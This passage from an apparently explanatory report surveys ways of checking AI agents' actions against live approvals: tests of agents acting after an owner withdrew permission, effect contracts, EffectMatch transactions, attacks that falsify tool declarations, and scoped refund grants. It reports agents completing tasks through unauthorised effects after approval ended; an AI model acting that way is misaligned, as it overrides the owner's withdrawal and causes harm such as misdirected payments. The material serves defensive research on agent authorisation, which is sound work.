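In one test, removing the coherence check allowed a write that mixed two approvals, and restoring the check blocked it. This mixing appeared only in cases constructed for the study, not in any of the 17 advisories, so it may be rare in practice. The check is still simple to add because it only compares identifiers.

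### How agents respond when authority changes

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* tested whether agents notice that their authority has ended and stop by themselves, using five models on 18 tasks, with two different changes per task. The instructions permitted an action only while the approval and its conditions still held, but no software enforced this rule. After the agent had begun to prepare or carry out the action, the owner withdrew the approval or altered a fact it depended on. In some runs the agent received no signal, in others it received a notice, and in others it had a tool for checking the current status.

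The table shows how often each model completed the task through an unauthorised effect:

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

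Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's API refused some of the runs.

Without a signal, the agents could not discover many of the changes. Their ordinary reading tools could have revealed 14 of the 36, but GPT still went ahead without authority in 8 of those and Sonnet in 9. The status tool helped only when a model used it, and GPT checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, compared with 12 for Sonnet.

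Notices worked very well for the three strongest models, but a notice has to arrive before the model acts. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice happened because it prepared the action and carried it out in one step. LangChain's approval feature gives no model a chance to react, because it pauses a call, waits for a person's answer and then runs the call without rechecking the facts. In tests of this feature, all 28 writes went through after the facts had changed, but none did when a check ran before the tool.

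A refusal doesn't have to end the task. In a coding experiment, the owner silently withdrew permission to publish to the live system. GPT, Fable and Sonnet each had four runs with a check on the approval and four without. Without the check, the agent published code that passed its tests to the live system in all 12 runs. With the check, it never did, and in 11 of the 12 runs it published to a separately approved staging system instead. The instructions had named that fallback, so this was easier than finding an alternative unaided.

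### When declared effects include the real ones

To decide before an action runs, software needs a reliable account of what the action will do. Wei and Xiong prove what follows if it has one. As before, κ(*c*) is the set of effects that the effect contract declares for a call *c*, and *C* is the set that the grant permits. Write Effects(*c*) for the effects that actually occur. The argument has two premises:

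1. Effects(*c*) ⊆ κ(*c*), so the contract leaves nothing out.
2. Every effect passes through an enforcement point, which allows the call only if κ(*c*) ⊆ *C*.

By the first premise, any effect *e* that occurs is in κ(*c*). By the second, an enforcement point has checked the call, so everything in κ(*c*) is also in *C*. Therefore *e* is in *C*, and no effect falls outside the grant.

The proof is short because the premises already contain nearly all of the conclusion. Stale consent makes the first premise hard to satisfy. Wei and Xiong calculate κ(*c*) from the operation, its arguments and the service, not from the state when the operation runs. If the argument is "original payment method", a complete contract has to include every card that the customer might have saved by the time the refund runs. A grant for the card ending 0312 doesn't permit all of those, so the enforcement point would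 refuse the refund even if the card hadn't changed. To avoid this, the payment service would have to first select a specific card and declare the effect for that card alone.

The second premise fails whenever an agent has another route to the same effect, such as a browser or its own key. Wei and Xiong would put enforcement points in the agent's runtime, the MCP gateway, the device's operating system, the service itself and the connections between agents. A gap in any of them could leave some effects unchecked.

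### Services that can't show an effect in advance

A dry run predicts an action's effects and can miss some of them. Databases often have triggers, small programs that run automatically when a record changes. *Beyond Approved Actions* describes an agent with approval to mark invoice 4711 as paid, in a database where a trigger also creates a notification. The call succeeds and the invoice has the right status, so someone who checks only the invoice would miss the notification.

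The paper's system, EffectMatch, runs the command inside a database transaction and holds the transaction open so that it can check the real changes while they can still be undone. The invoice has then changed and the notification exists, but neither change is permanent. EffectMatch compares all the changes in the tables it covers with the approved outcome, finds the unapproved notification and cancels both changes.

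On three database tasks, the researchers planted triggers that added a write, left out a row or altered a value. A rule that examined only the submitted command let all 27 faulty runs through, while EffectMatch stopped all 27 and completed all nine correct runs. In a separate test where unapproved writes were visible in the command, the rule caught all nine. The planted faults show why software has to check the result, but they don't show how often such faults occur in business databases.

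EffectMatch can hold a change open only if the service allows it. The paper distinguishes three situations:

| What the service supports | What the software can do | What happens if the effect is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a change for inspection, as a database can | Examine the actual result before commit | It discards the change |
| Safe retries, with all requests passing through one gateway | Build the request from the approved effect and read the result afterwards | It records the mismatch and stops later steps |
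| Neither | Restrict the request and examine any evidence available afterwards | It stops later steps, but may not be able to tell what happened |

The shop can't hold the payment company's database open, so Maria's refund would probably fall into one of the last two rows. The gateway could then stop the agent from telling the customer that the refund had arrived, but it couldn't recover $80 sent to the wrong card. For such services, a narrow request and a check inside the service matter more than an inspection afterwards.

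### Wrong declarations

An incomplete contract breaks this guarantee silently, so Wei and Xiong require the service's operator, or an auditor it has authorised, to sign each contract. Their design also records every contract in a public log. Anyone who steals the signing key can issue false contracts that look genuine until the owner revokes the key.

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, examine attacks that change a tool's declarations instead of trying to fool the agent. In the system they studied, false claims about what a tool needs and does were more dangerous than a false risk label. Their defence combines signatures, a trusted reference copy of each declaration and a comparison of each tool's output with its declared effects. On a simulated set of 100 tools, only the full combination stopped every attack they modelled. The defence also depends on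 nobody tampering with the reference copy.

Software can also derive the declaration from the tool's code. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses static analysis, which examines every possible path through a program without running it. In one example, the analysis finds that a tool described as "writes content to file" also sends usage statistics over the network.

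The code alone often can't show which file a tool will write, because the agent supplies the path later. Adam and colleagues therefore have developers wrap each such operation in a small sandbox, which checks the actual path or web address against the policy for that call. The analysis verifies that the developer hasn't omitted a sandbox or changed its settings.

The researchers tested three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. In one, an agent publishes a project that may contain a secret key. Code analysis alone stopped all three harmful versions but also blocked one harmless one. A fixed sandbox around the whole tool server blocked one harmless version and let two harmful ones through. Combining code analysis with small sandboxes gave the right result in all six cases. Six replayed sessions can show only that the idea works, and the researchers supplied a correct policy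 for each.

The prototype analyses tools written in Rust, and Adam and colleagues expect more false alarms with Python and JavaScript, which many tool servers use. The client needs proof that the server is running the code that was analysed. The analysis does not cover shell commands, databases or web services, so it could show that Maria's refund tool contacts only the payment company, but not which card the company will credit.

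### A scoped grant as the standard for the check

Effect-local authorisation needs a record of what someone authorised. Maria's "yes" to `payments.refund` is too broad, because it would match a refund to any card. A scoped grant can serve as the record if it includes the details that might change, such as the card.

Maria's original request didn't mention a card. The approval prompt showed "card ending 0312" because the gateway looked it up, but if the gateway doesn't save the card in the grant, the later check has nothing to compare with the new one. The entry for order 4417 could look like this:

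```json
{
  "effect": "refund_to_card",
  "target": "order:4417",
  "destination": "card:c58f (ending 0312)",
  "max_usd": 80,
  "uses": 1
}
```

Just before the refund runs, the payment service works out its concrete effect and compares it with this entry:

| Effect at the moment of payment | Result |
|---|---|
| $80 to the card ending 0312 | Run |
| $70 to the card ending 0312, because the customer has already received $10 | Run |
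| $80 to the card ending 6120 | Refuse and send Maria a new request |
| $80 to the card ending 0312, plus an email to the customer | Refuse and send Maria a new request |

The second row passes because the entry sets a maximum, which suits a refund but not every task. EffectMatch also treats a missing change as a mismatch, which makes more sense when an agent has to copy every customer record. The grant therefore needs to specify whether it permits anything up to a limit or requires an exact result.

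The two controls also work together when one grant covers many actions. Under commit-time authorisation, a standing permission can count as a live approval if its issuer uses the recorded scope to authorise each exact effect separately. Maria could approve 20 refunds at once, and the payment service would still check each card and amount as the money moved. She would get another prompt only if an effect fell outside the list.

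The check is only as strict as the grant. If Maria approved refunds to "whatever card the customer has saved", her grant would cover the card ending 6120, so the refund would pass the payment service's check and go to the thief.
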